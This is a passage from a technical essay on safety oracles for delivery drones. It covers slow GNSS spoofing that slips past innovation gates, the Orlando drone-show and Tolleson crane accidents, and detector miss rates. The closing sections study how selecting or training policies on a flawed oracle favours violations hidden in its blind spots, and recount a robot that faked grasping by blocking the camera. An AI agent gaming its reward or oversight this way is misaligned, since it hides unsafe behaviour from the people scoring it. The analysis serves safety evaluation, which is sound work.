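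If the false drift is 20 centimetres per second and the receiver gives five fixes a second, $\delta$ is 4 centimetres. With $K$ at 0.1 and no noise, the innovation settles at 0.4 metres. For a receiver with an expected error of 1 metre, a gate of 5 corresponds to about 5.3 metres, so the innovation stays below a tenth of the limit. After one minute the estimate is wrong by 11.6 metres. In this simple filter, the drift could be as fast as 2.6 metres per second before the gate rejected anything. A filter that also estimates velocity can follow a steady drift more closely, which makes the innovation even smaller.

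The test can also reject a correct sensor. If the false drift stops abruptly after that minute and the receiver reports the true position again, the innovation jumps to 11.6 metres, so the filter rejects the fix and logs a GNSS fault starting when GNSS recovers.

The drone between the tall buildings can have the same problem without any false signal. After 2 kilometres, its odometry is wrong by 20 metres. If the filter's estimate of its own error is still 2 metres, the first good satellite fix gives a ratio of 8.9 and the filter rejects it. With an estimate of 20 metres, the ratio would be 1.0 and the filter would accept the fix. While the filter rejects fixes, its estimated error grows and the gate widens, so it may eventually accept GNSS again. Until then, the drone keeps navigating by the wrong position.

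An oracle that ignores the fixes a filter rejects will repeat the filter's mistake when those fixes are correct, and one that uses only the receiver will treat false drift as real movement. Disagreement between the filter and the receiver is still useful evidence. A conservative oracle could mark the flight as undecided whenever the filter rejects fixes for more than a second or two.

### How well detectors find gradual errors

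Tests for large residuals detect abrupt offsets well but miss slow drift until the error is large, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025). Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, measured this on simulated drones running the real ArduPilot software. Eight drones flew together while the simulator added a false drift of 20 centimetres per second to all their satellite positions. The drones ended up about 10.1 metres off course. In 20 runs, ArduPilot's built-in checks raised no alarms on any drone.

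In a separate demonstration with one drone, the false drift displaced it by 1.1, 3.4 and then 5.6 metres while its telemetry showed no displacement. A geofence oracle that read this telemetry would have computed the distance to the fence as if the drone were in its planned position. When the false signal ended abruptly, the built-in check did trip, as the arithmetic above predicts.

The innovations still contained evidence of the drift. Park and Yoo ran a separate monitor on the recorded sequence of innovations, which is a stronger test than checking each one against a gate. In the worked example, a minute of flight supplies 300 innovations, and averaging them reduces the random part to about 6 centimetres, so a steady offset of 40 centimetres is easy to detect. If the drift is forty times slower, the offset is 1 centimetre and cannot be distinguished from the noise.

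The monitor detected the drift in all 20 runs at each rate tested, from 20 down to 2 centimetres per second. At 12 m/s the delivery drone covers its 3 kilometres in just over four minutes, so a drift slower than those tested could move it by at most 5 metres, a third of the way to the fence. The monitor's main weakness is false alarms. It raised one false alarm in ten runs without an attack, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The sensors were also simulated, and real innovations contain slow patterns, such as those from reflected signals, that a monitor could mistake for an attack.

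Comparing the positions of neighbouring drones does not help if the same error shifts them all, because the measured distances between the drones still match their satellite positions. Park and Yoo tried two published checks of this type, and both did about as well as chance. One of them, which tests whether all the positions and distances are consistent, flagged 1 of 60 attacks at drift rates of 5 to 20 centimetres per second.

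A position reference outside GNSS restores detection, up to a limit set by the reference's own drift. Suppose the reference can drift at up to $\gamma$ centimetres per second during a flight of length $T$. The detector has to tolerate a difference of $\gamma T$, because that much can arise without an attack. In the worst case the reference drifts in the same direction as the false signal and hides another $\gamma T$. If the false drift has speed $v$ and starts at time $t_s$, the detector notices it only when $v(T - t_s) > 2\gamma T$, or

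$$v > \frac{2\gamma}{1 - t_s/T}$$

For a drift that starts a quarter of the way through the flight, the limit is $2.67\gamma$. In simulation, Park and Yoo measured $2.66\gamma$ plus 1.3 centimetres per second, which they attribute to sensor noise. If the reference drifts at 1 centimetre per second, a false drift of just under 4 centimetres per second would go unnoticed. Over the remaining 60 seconds of their 80-second flights, that adds up to about 2.4 metres. A geofence oracle's margin can cover an error of that size.

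*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for the false signals themselves. A transmitter on the ground is much closer than a satellite, so its signals reach separated drones with a slightly different geometry than real satellite signals would. The difference is tiny when the drones fly close together. In simulation, spreading them over 300 metres instead of 90 made the evidence in one of the tests about 123 times stronger. The method is promising for swarms, but a delivery drone usually flies alone.

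Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, used the agent's own predictions to detect spoofing. They trained a simulated drone by reinforcement learning to reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. The agent included a critic, a neural network that predicts how much reward is still to come. On normal flights, the critic's prediction settled towards zero as the drone approached the goal. After the simulated attack began, the prediction stayed low, and a statistical method for finding change points detected the shift with close to perfect accuracy over 20 test episodes. Simple thresholds on the prediction and a standard test for a changed average often missed the attack, and a neural network trained on normal flights gave more false alarms.

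The attack in these tests was gradual from one reading to the next but large overall. It pulled the estimated position to a fixed point within 50 time steps, so the drone appeared to stop making progress towards its goal. Under a steady 20-metre offset, the drone would still appear to reach the goal normally. The critic's predictions would look normal too, because it reads the same position estimate as the rest of the agent. Near-perfect detection of the attack is therefore weak evidence that a steady offset, the kind of error a geofence oracle misses, would be detected.

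### Spoofing around the Baltic

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Most also lack a way for a receiver to confirm who sent them, although Europe's Galileo system recently introduced one, as Strohmeier, Figuet and Monstein explain. Drones are therefore vulnerable to both jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, so the receiver loses its fix. The loss appears in the log, but the drone then has to rely on odometry, which drifts. Under spoofing, the receiver keeps reporting a position, but it is false.

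In 2026, drones repeatedly flew into the wrong country. Defense News reports that one struck an oil depot in Latvia on May 7, a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia on May 19, and a drone alert closed Vilnius airport the next day. Most of the drones that crossed into Baltic airspace in the preceding months were Ukrainian and headed for targets in Russia. Ukraine and Lithuania blame Russian spoofing, but Russia denies steering the drones and accuses the Baltic states of helping Ukraine's attacks.

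There is strong evidence of Russian interference in general. Researchers from Poland and the United States traced signals to two places on the coast of Kaliningrad, both next to known Russian electronic-warfare units, and Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025. It is harder to establish from outside what happened to each drone. Ukraine says it never plans routes through allied airspace. If that is right, these drones broke a rule much like a geofence, and an onboard check that used the spoofed position could have shown them still outside Latvia or Estonia.

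GPS spoofing and jamming also affect airliners. *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026), a BBC World Service report republished in El Mostrador, gives figures from the consultancy SkAI Data Services. Cases in the Baltic region rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025. In the Gulf, 14 flights reported spoofing in January 2026, 99 in February and 5,381 in March, after the war with Iran began. Worldwide, spoofing or jamming affected an average of more than 800 flights a day in 2026.

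Six countries around the Baltic reported a much higher count to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Interference affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025 and 27.4% of the region's flights in April, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. The share was above 42% in some areas, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Thousands of flights in Europe affected by Russian GPS jamming* (2025). The six countries counted jamming as well as spoofing, so their total is not directly comparable with SkAI's. Interference continued into late 2026. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, and climb again before landing safely.

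These numbers are a poor guide to the risk for a delivery drone. A transmitter near the ground can reach an airliner at an altitude of 10 kilometres from about 400 kilometres away. For a drone at 60 metres, the curve of the Earth blocks the signal beyond about 30 kilometres, and buildings shorten the range further. A drone that flies away from such transmitters may never receive a spoofed signal.

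Most of the recorded errors are also very large. In late May 2026, a Royal Air Force plane carrying the British defence secretary over Estonia appeared 300 kilometres away, moving at 11 km/h above a lake near St Petersburg. More than 100 passenger aircraft broadcast false positions the same day, according to a BBC report that A Gazeta carried in Portuguese. An innovation test would reject a 300-kilometre jump at once. Analysts find spoofing largely by looking for implausible positions in such broadcasts, so an error of 20 metres would probably never enter the statistics, and they can't be used to tell how common small errors are.

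### The Orlando drone show

A geofence can fail even when every position is accurate. On December 21, 2024, the company Sky Elements launched 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, for a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Some collided and fell. One flew into the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a collision at a drone show. During setup, about five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and restarted the whole fleet. Two drones still showed faults, so the crew removed them and started the countdown. The drones normally rise in even layers, but this time the layers rose unevenly. The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was out of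 line. The drones ran into one another as they lit up and moved to their first picture.

The operator's review of the flight logs showed that the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the geofence too close to the audience. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves a point at distance $R$ from the centre by

$$2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

For 7 degrees this is $0.122R$, or about 12 metres at a distance of 100 metres from the centre.

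The NTSB published its final report on September 15, 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), investigators found a second placement error, in which the pilot had entered the show's centre about 5 metres from where it should have been. This also led the software to assign drones to the wrong flight paths. The misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. At around 106 metres from the centre, the rotation would account for 13 metres of that and the offset for 5, if both errors pushed the same way. When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.

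The pilot's laptop also still had a geofence buffer of 5 metres, although Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer to 1 metre twelve days earlier. The buffer apparently set how far beyond the show area the drones could fly before reaching the fence, so the larger value moved the fence outwards and left less space between it and the audience.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show correctly over the launch site. Neither the preliminary report nor the accounts of the final report mention a faulty sensor. The company had no formal procedure for a second person to verify the show's position, heading and fence settings before launch.

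The flight data include a geofence violation. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* reports that the drone that hit the boy climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and then came down, reaching up to 106 km/h before it crossed the fence. At that speed a drone covers 18 metres in about 0.6 seconds. An oracle would have marked this flight as unsafe because of the violation in its last moments. But it would have marked as safe the flights of drones that stayed inside the misplaced fence, even though they also flew closer to the audience than planned.

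The geometry explains why. Let $T$ stand for the placement error, meaning the rotation and the shift together. The software applied $T$ to the flight paths and to the fence, and rotating and shifting two things together does not change the distance between them:

$$d_{T(F)}(T(p)) = d_F(p)$$

The show and its fence were misplaced together, so a drone that should have flown 10 metres inside the fence still did. Only the distance to the audience changed, and the software's coordinate frame did not include the audience. The innovation test cannot reveal such an error because it compares measured positions with predicted ones and never uses the fence. Better satellite receivers would have made the drones follow the misplaced flight paths more precisely. Even a separate geofence unit with its own receiver, such as NASA's Safeguard, would miss the error if the operator loaded the same misplaced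 fence into it.

The pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years. He told investigators that "maybe another 5–10 minutes" and one more run through the checklist would have made the difference. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, locked flight settings and independent verification of the show's parameters. The second pilot's check will help most if it includes a physical test. If the crew had carried one drone to the front row of the audience and checked its position in the software, it would have appeared about 18 metres too close to the show.

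## People and obstacles that were never detected

A position error can shift a drone's recorded track towards or away from the fence, so the oracle can fail a safe flight or pass an unsafe one. Missing a person, however, cannot worsen the score under the separation rule, because the oracle uses the smallest distance to any person it has detected. Leaving someone out either raises that distance or doesn't change it.

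### How a miss raises the score

Take a drone that has to stay 10 metres from people, with one person 4 metres away and another 25 metres away. If the detector finds both, the smallest distance is 4 metres and the flight fails. If it misses the nearer person, the smallest distance becomes 25 metres and the flight passes with 15 metres to spare. Write $Q$ for the people present and $D$ for those the detector finds. If their measured positions are correct and $D$ is part of $Q$, then

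$$\min_{q \in D} \lVert p - q \rVert \;\ge\; \min_{q \in Q} \lVert p - q \rVert$$

False detections can make the oracle report a violation on a safe flight. If a developer raises the detector's confidence threshold to remove them, the oracle will report fewer of these false violations, but it will also miss real violations because the detector will overlook more real people.

Missed detections distort comparisons between software versions. Suppose two versions fly the same 100 routes in the same way, and each route passes within 10 metres of one person. Version A detects 90 of these people and version B detects 60. The oracle records 90 violations for A and 60 for B, so B looks safer only because its detector is worse.

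Real drones also steer around the people they detect. If the planner does this perfectly, every remaining violation involves someone the detector missed, so the oracle reports no violations whether the detector misses 1% of people or 50%.

Brief misses matter too, because the oracle needs a detection near the moment of closest approach. If the detector finds someone at 14 metres, loses them while the drone passes at 4 metres and finds them again at 14 metres, the oracle records a minimum distance of 14 metres. An oracle that scores the flight afterwards can estimate the missing positions by assuming the person stayed between the two known ones.

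### Why detectors miss people from the air

People look very small from a drone. In HERIDAL, a set of aerial wilderness photographs used to test search software, most people in the test images take up between 0.01% and 0.08% of a 4000 by 3000 pixel picture. Detectors often shrink an image before processing it, which removes much of the little detail they show.

In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on the HERIDAL dataset and tested it on their own footage of a person in red walking along a trail of bright gravel. At a height of 117 metres, with the whole frame shrunk to 640 pixels across, the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring detections in 2% of samples. Cutting the frame into 24 full-resolution tiles raised this to 92% but took 24 times as much computation. At 9 metres, the shrunken frame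 did better, with 69% against 4% for the tiles. A delivery drone works at both heights, so a setting that finds people during the cruise could fail close to the ground, where separation matters most.

Clothing, posture and cover also matter. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person in earth-coloured clothes lying still in the open at 117 metres, sitting still by a tree at 90 metres, and keeping still half hidden under branches at 60 metres. The best YOLO11n setting had this person among its top 16 detections in 0% to 7.5% of samples. With a bright vest, the figure reached 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres, but no more than 33% at 117 metres. The clips show one person at one site, and height, posture and cover changed together, so their effects cannot be separated. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) also found, in data from road vehicles,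 that detectors did worse on standing, sitting or lying pedestrians than on moving ones. Someone asleep on the grass is hard to detect and also unlikely to move out of the way.

Poor light and bad weather can reduce detection much further. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three differently designed detectors on HERIDAL and on SARD, a set of lower-altitude drone video of actors playing injured or lost people. The images were digitally altered to add darkness, smoke, dust, rain and blur. The confidence thresholds stayed at the values that worked best in clear images, as they would on a real flight. These are the ranges of recall, the share of people present that a detector finds, at the strongest level of each effect.

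| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Rain | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 33–48% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The large differences for rain and blur come at least partly from the test design. The test used longer rain streaks and blur in larger images, so both were several times longer relative to the people on HERIDAL.

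The darkest setting left about 4.5% of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to dim dusk. With a third of the light left, one detector found 45% of the people on HERIDAL, another found 5% and the third found nobody. Those images evidently still contained enough information to find many of the people. On 300 real night images from another drone dataset, one of the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Those were city scenes, unlike its training data, so darkness was probably not the only reason it missed people.

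Shade is a related problem. When a camera sets its exposure for a sunlit street, a person in a building's shadow appears dark, and brightening the image also brightens the noise. Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened whole images, so their results are only limited evidence of the effects of shade.

When the detectors in *AegisBench* found a person, the bounding box usually stayed on that person. The detectors missed people far more often than they misplaced a box, so an operator rarely sees a misplaced box that would reveal the failure.

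### How far to trust published miss rates

The figures for clear daylight are probably too optimistic for a drone that flies somewhere new. Venkat and Anjali tested YOLO11n on HERIDAL locations kept out of training. It found 45% of people at 0.87 false detections per image, and 53% at 1.68. On HIT-UAV, a set of thermal images taken from drones, it found 54.5% of people in recordings kept out of training, at 0.14 false detections per image.

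These results are well below the 75–79% that Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured on HERIDAL's official test images. Different models and thresholds account for some of the gap, and overlap between training and test images may account for more. In the repackaged copy of HERIDAL that Venkat and Anjali used, 66 of the 103 published test images were exact copies of training images, though Venkat and Anjali make no claim about other copies. A delivery company opening in a new town would be more cautious to start by assuming that its detector will miss about half of the people rather than a quarter, although residents on a street differ from hikers on a mountain.

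Results were worse in a real search. Venkat and Anjali describe how Manzini and Murphy took a detector that had found 84% of the people in the HERIDAL dataset and ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. It produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

Every measured miss rate depends on human labels, and labellers miss things too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked widely used datasets of street scenes and everyday photographs and found objects missing from the original labels. If a labeller and a detector both overlook a person, the test does not count a miss. People who are hard to see are the most likely to be missed by both, so published rates understate the misses that matter most here.

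### Detections that the software throws away

Detectors also produce false detections that last a single frame, and software often removes these by requiring evidence from several frames. The landing-site selection method in *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) accumulates evidence over time so that brief errors have little effect. This filtering can also discard detections of a real person who is visible only briefly.

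If the software processes two frames per second and confirms a person only after three detections in a row, a drone flying at 12 m/s covers 12 metres between the first detection and the third. If someone steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead, the software confirms them only when the drone reaches them. If the detector finds the person in half of all frames, independently each time, the chance that it finds them in three given frames is 12.5%.

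A monitor can treat a sudden detection as a reason for caution. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out between parked vehicles. The monitor stopped the car if a detection appeared too suddenly to be plausible or if the camera image lost contrast. In 53 runs with various image faults, 15% would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and the monitor prevented half of those accidents. But its stops also cut the time the car spent driving by 80%, which would make it impractical for a delivery company.

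An oracle that scores recorded flights can be more cautious because it doesn't have to stop the drone. It can keep discarded detections in a second list and mark a flight as undecided if any of them lies within the separation limit. People then have to spend time reviewing false detections.

### Monitors for emergency landing

Some of the most thorough tests of monitors for drone perception concern emergency landing. A drone that can no longer work out its position over a city has to choose a landing spot from its camera image, and a wrong choice could put it on a busy road. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet built a system that chooses the spot in two stages.

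In the first stage, a neural network labels every pixel as road, building, car, tree, low vegetation, human or background. It works on a shrunken image, because processing the full one would take about a minute. The software then looks for circles of ground with no road, car or building in them and ranks them by hazard. In the second stage, the monitor crops a small patch around the best candidate from the original image and runs the same network on it at full resolution. If the network finds a pixel of a forbidden class, the monitor rejects the spot and tries the next one. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

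The test used 70 images of cities from a height of about 50 metres, first unaltered and then with simulated faults.

| Condition | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.6% | 10.5% |
| Changed brightness | 86.3% | 16.5% |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% |

In clear images, the monitor caught four out of five dangerous spots that the first stage had proposed, even though it used the same camera and network. It caught them because it checked a full-resolution patch, which still contained detail that had been lost when the image was shrunk for the first stage. Fog removes detail before the camera records it, and in foggy images the monitor accepted a third of the unsafe spots.

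The researchers also tried a stricter rule, which rejects a spot if the network gives substantial probability to a dangerous label as well as a safe one. In clear images it caught 90% of unsafe spots but also rejected 19% of safe ones. Another method ran the network ten times with parts of it randomly switched off, to see whether its output varied. This hardly changed the results and added about 35 seconds per image, compared with 2 seconds for the simple monitor. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), an earlier version of the system discarded large areas of road that the network had overlooked but missed many other regions containing roads.

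These figures do not measure how often people were detected. The drone comes down under a parachute, so the designers did not count ground with people on it as unsafe, and they scored it as less dangerous than trees. A separation oracle would need a different list of forbidden labels and a new test.

Rejecting most unsafe landing spots may also improve safety less than expected. In Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, a monitor of this kind rejected 80% of unsafe spots but removed only about a third of the hazard, measured at the spot where the drone would finally land. The difference arises because the monitor also rejects good spots, and if no other good spot is in view, the drone has to land somewhere worse.

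Other monitors try to predict when a detector has missed something. *LFA* (2026) trains a monitor for road vehicles to flag any frame in which the detector missed at least one object, because a detector with a good average score can still miss a pedestrian. An oracle could use this flag to change its answer from "nobody nearby" to "unknown". But the monitor learns from labelled examples, so it can't learn from cases where the labellers missed the person too. Ferreira and colleagues report that results for perception monitors conflict, and that several methods that did well in their original papers did poorly in an independent comparison.

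A simpler check may be more useful for the worst conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can measure ambient light directly. An oracle could refuse to pass flights made in light where the detector is known to fail. Information from outside the camera can also help. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (2026) gives a language model satellite images and facts such as the time of day and a football match nearby, so it can rule out landing sites where a crowd is likely. This works even if the drone's camera detects nobody, though it can't locate an individual person.

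### Estimating how many people two detectors missed

If nobody counted the people on the street, developers can run a second detector on the recorded images and estimate the total from the overlap. The method comes from counting fish and birds. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of people that the two detectors find, $m$ the number that both find, and $N$ the unknown total. If finding a person with one detector makes it neither more nor less likely that the other finds them, the second detector should find the same share of the first detector's people as it finds of everyone. So $m/n_1 = n_2/N$, which gives

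$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply this to two people searching the same literature and derive the number that both missed:

$$\hat{X} = \frac{(n_1 - m)(n_2 - m)}{m}$$

Suppose there are 100 people and each detector finds 80. If the misses are independent, the second detector finds 80% of the first one's 80 people, so the overlap is 64 and the estimate is 6,400/64, or 100. Together they have found 96 different people, and the second formula correctly gives 4 missed. If the overlap is 76 instead, the estimate falls to about 84. The detectors have found 84 different people, so the method gives almost no missed people, although 16 were missed.

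For two detectors that each find a fraction $p$ of people, with correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the expected overlap is $N[p^2 + \rho p(1-p)]$, and the estimate comes out at about

$$\hat{N} \approx N\,\frac{p}{p + \rho(1-p)}$$

With 100 people and $p$ at 0.8, this gives the following.

| Correlation of misses | Found by both | Actually missed by both | Estimated missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
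| 0 | 64 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 65.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 12 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 76 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

As the detectors become more alike, they miss more people together and the estimate of missed people falls.

An overlap of 76 can occur without any link between the detectors. If 16 of the 100 people are in shade too deep for either detector, and each detector independently finds 80 of the other 84, the expected overlap is about 76. The estimate of 84 is then correct for the people in the open but omits the 16 in the shade. Webster and Kemp warn that if some items are much harder to find than others, both searchers can miss most of them and overestimate how complete their search was.

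*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the method. The population must not change between the two searches, everyone must be equally easy to find, the searches must be independent, and nobody may be matched wrongly. On a drone, matching can fail if the two detectors report the same person at positions several metres apart and the software counts two people. That lowers $m$ and makes the estimate too high, so the method can overestimate as well as underestimate.

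The method is also imprecise when the detectors find few people. If each detector finds the same two people, a corrected formula from Webster and Kemp gives an average of 0.5 people missed, with a standard deviation of 1.5. That is far too uncertain to judge one flight, so developers would have to pool data from many flights.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how often seven object detectors made errors on the same objects in images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19% of objects. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, a similar model, were both wrong on 16%, while YOLOv8n and FCOS, which has a different design, were both wrong on 8%. Five detectors of different designs still shared errors on 4% of objects.

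All five use the same camera. A sensor that works on another principle, such as a thermal camera, would fail for different reasons. In *On the estimation of population size*, Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017) try to correct for dependence statistically, using data divided into groups, but no correction can recover a group that appears on neither list.

A large estimate of missed people is therefore a useful warning if the matching is sound, but a small estimate is weak evidence that the detectors found everyone. If everyone in a test carries a position tracker, developers know the true number of people and can measure the miss rate directly.

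### The crane in Tolleson

An oracle's list can omit obstacles for the same reasons it omits people, and also because it is out of date. On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The NTSB's factual narrative, reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports, describes the sequence of events.

Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the surrounding area from rooftops each morning and around midday. That day they made the first scan at about 6:58 and found no obstacles. The crane's crew raised it between 7:30 and 8:00. The crane's operator later estimated that it was raised to about 60 metres and that the drones struck its boom at 46 to 50 metres. The drones' planned height was about 61 metres.

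The first drone's data stopped at 9:49, when it was at its planned height and about 46 metres short of the crane. The second drone left the base more than seven minutes later. According to NTSB Reports, it dropped from about 61 to 18 metres within four seconds at 9:58, and contact with it was lost about 49 metres beyond the crane. These positions are consistent with a fall after hitting the boom, but the narrative does not establish when the impact happened. Both drones suffered substantial damage and battery fires, and nobody was hurt.

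An oracle that took its obstacles from the morning scan would have judged both planned routes safe, because the crane was not yet up. The drones also carried their own perception system, but the NTSB narrative does not describe what it detected or identify a cause, so these crashes are not evidence that the system failed to detect the crane. It might have detected the boom too late, or another part of the software might have failed to respond.

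Amazon told CNN that it had completed an internal review and was confident there was no problem with the drones or their supporting technology. It still added more visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. These inspections address the problem that the crane was raised after the scan, but they do not explain why the onboard system, which Amazon says is designed to detect and avoid obstacles, did not keep either drone clear of it.

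The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots in the United States, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. That inference is reasonable but doesn't identify the problem. The two drones were the same model and flew for the same operator after the same scan, so the second flight was hardly an independent test of whether the route was clear. The second drone took off after the first was lost, even though that loss was the most useful new information.

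### The cables in Waco and Huntington Woods

On November 18, 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden after a delivery. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the propellers had some damage and that the drone then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which it looks for a clear spot and lands. Amazon reported the incident, apologised and paid for the cable's repair. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not, because the event fell below its threshold.

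A similar accident happened in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, in November 2026. An MK30 had just made a delivery when it struck a fibre-optic cable while climbing and lost a propeller. The customer said the drone had been underneath the cable and rose into it. The drone came down on a neighbour's garage, causing minor damage to the roof and no injuries. Mint quotes a preliminary FAA report that the drone also became entangled in power lines. The FAA is investigating, and the NTSB had not decided whether to do so when Mint reported the crash.

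Amazon said that safety is its top priority, that incidents are extremely rare and that it uses its investigations to improve the service. Its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. Amazon also says they can fly around obstacles that satellite images may not show, such as clotheslines.

The published accounts do not show whether either drone detected the cable. If a drone did detect it, the fault lay in planning or control, and a separation oracle reading the same detections could have reported the shrinking distance. Without a detection, the oracle would have had no distance to report, and the flight would have looked normal until the impact. Investigators would need the recorded detections and images to determine which happened.

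All three cases became public because the drones hit something. If a drone had passed half a metre from an undetected cable and flown home, its log would show an ordinary delivery.

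## What training does to a blind spot that agent and oracle share

A drone that rises into a cable it never detected has encountered its blind spot by chance. The rate of such collisions depends on the routes, the light and the weather, and changes little between software versions.

Two ordinary development steps can raise the rate, even if the agent intends nothing. Developers may test several versions and keep the one the oracle scores best, or they may train the agent on a reward computed from the inputs it shares with the oracle.

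### Choosing the version with the best score

An agent's policy is the method it uses to choose its actions. Suppose a company tests two policies. Policy A breaks a safety rule on 5% of flights, and the oracle detects every case. Policy B breaks the same rule on 8% of flights, but on 6% of flights the violation falls in the blind spot, so the oracle misses it.

| | Visible violations | Hidden violations | True rate | Oracle's report |
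|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Policy B | 2% | 6% | 8% | 2% |

The company chooses B and believes that it has cut violations by 60%. It has actually raised them by 60%.

How often selection goes wrong like this depends on how the visible rate $s$ and the hidden rate $h$ vary together across the candidates. If $h$ changes by an average of $b$ points for each one-point change in $s$, the true rate changes by an average of $1+b$ points. Choosing a lower $s$ reduces the true rate on average if $b$ is above −1. A better planner usually lowers both rates, which makes $b$ positive. If the versions fly alike and differ only in their object detectors, $b$ is −1, because every violation that disappears from the report becomes a hidden one. Between A and B, $b$ is −2.

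Even when selection lowers the true violation rate, the oracle's figures overstate the proportional improvement. Suppose 100 candidates have visible violation rates normally distributed around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and hidden rates that average 3% and are unrelated to the visible ones. The best-scoring candidate will have a visible rate of about 2.5%. The company sees violations fall by half, but the true rate falls only from 8% to 5.5%, and more than half of the remaining violations are hidden.

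Robotics laboratories already automate this kind of comparison. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests policies on real robot arms and uses a trained image classifier to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues describe the result of an error in such rankings as "the wrong checkpoint ships" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a policy). They consider ranking less risky than training on the score, because the candidates were not trained on the score and errors average out. But errors average out only if the checker is about equally wrong for every candidate, which is not true for A and B.

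### Training on the shared inputs

Selection is limited to the versions that exist, whereas training produces new behaviour and keeps changing it in whatever direction raises the reward. Suppose the reward subtracts 50 points whenever the drone's own detector reports a person within 10 metres. Two routes to the same house take equally long. On the sunlit one, the drone passes one person too closely per flight, and the detector finds 90% of people. On the shaded one it passes two people too closely, but the detector finds only 40%. The expected penalties are

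$$50 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50 \times 2 \times 0.4 = 40$$

Training steers the drone into the shade, where it flies too close to twice as many people. A missed person can only improve the separation score, so the detector's failures reduce the penalty. To learn this behavior, the agent only has to observe something that differs between the routes, such as its position on the map, and to have collected slightly more reward on one of them. It doesn't need a concept of shade or of being watched.

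When a position error gives two flights the same record, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. Flights with a hidden geofence breach become more common when they replace flights that score worse, or when they have some other advantage, such as being shorter.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. In its method, people repeatedly choose the better of two short clips, and software infers a reward that fits their choices and trains the agent on it. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators could not judge depth from that one viewpoint. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

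### Corrupted reward channels

In the same year, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave a general mathematical account of the problem. Each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent receives

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

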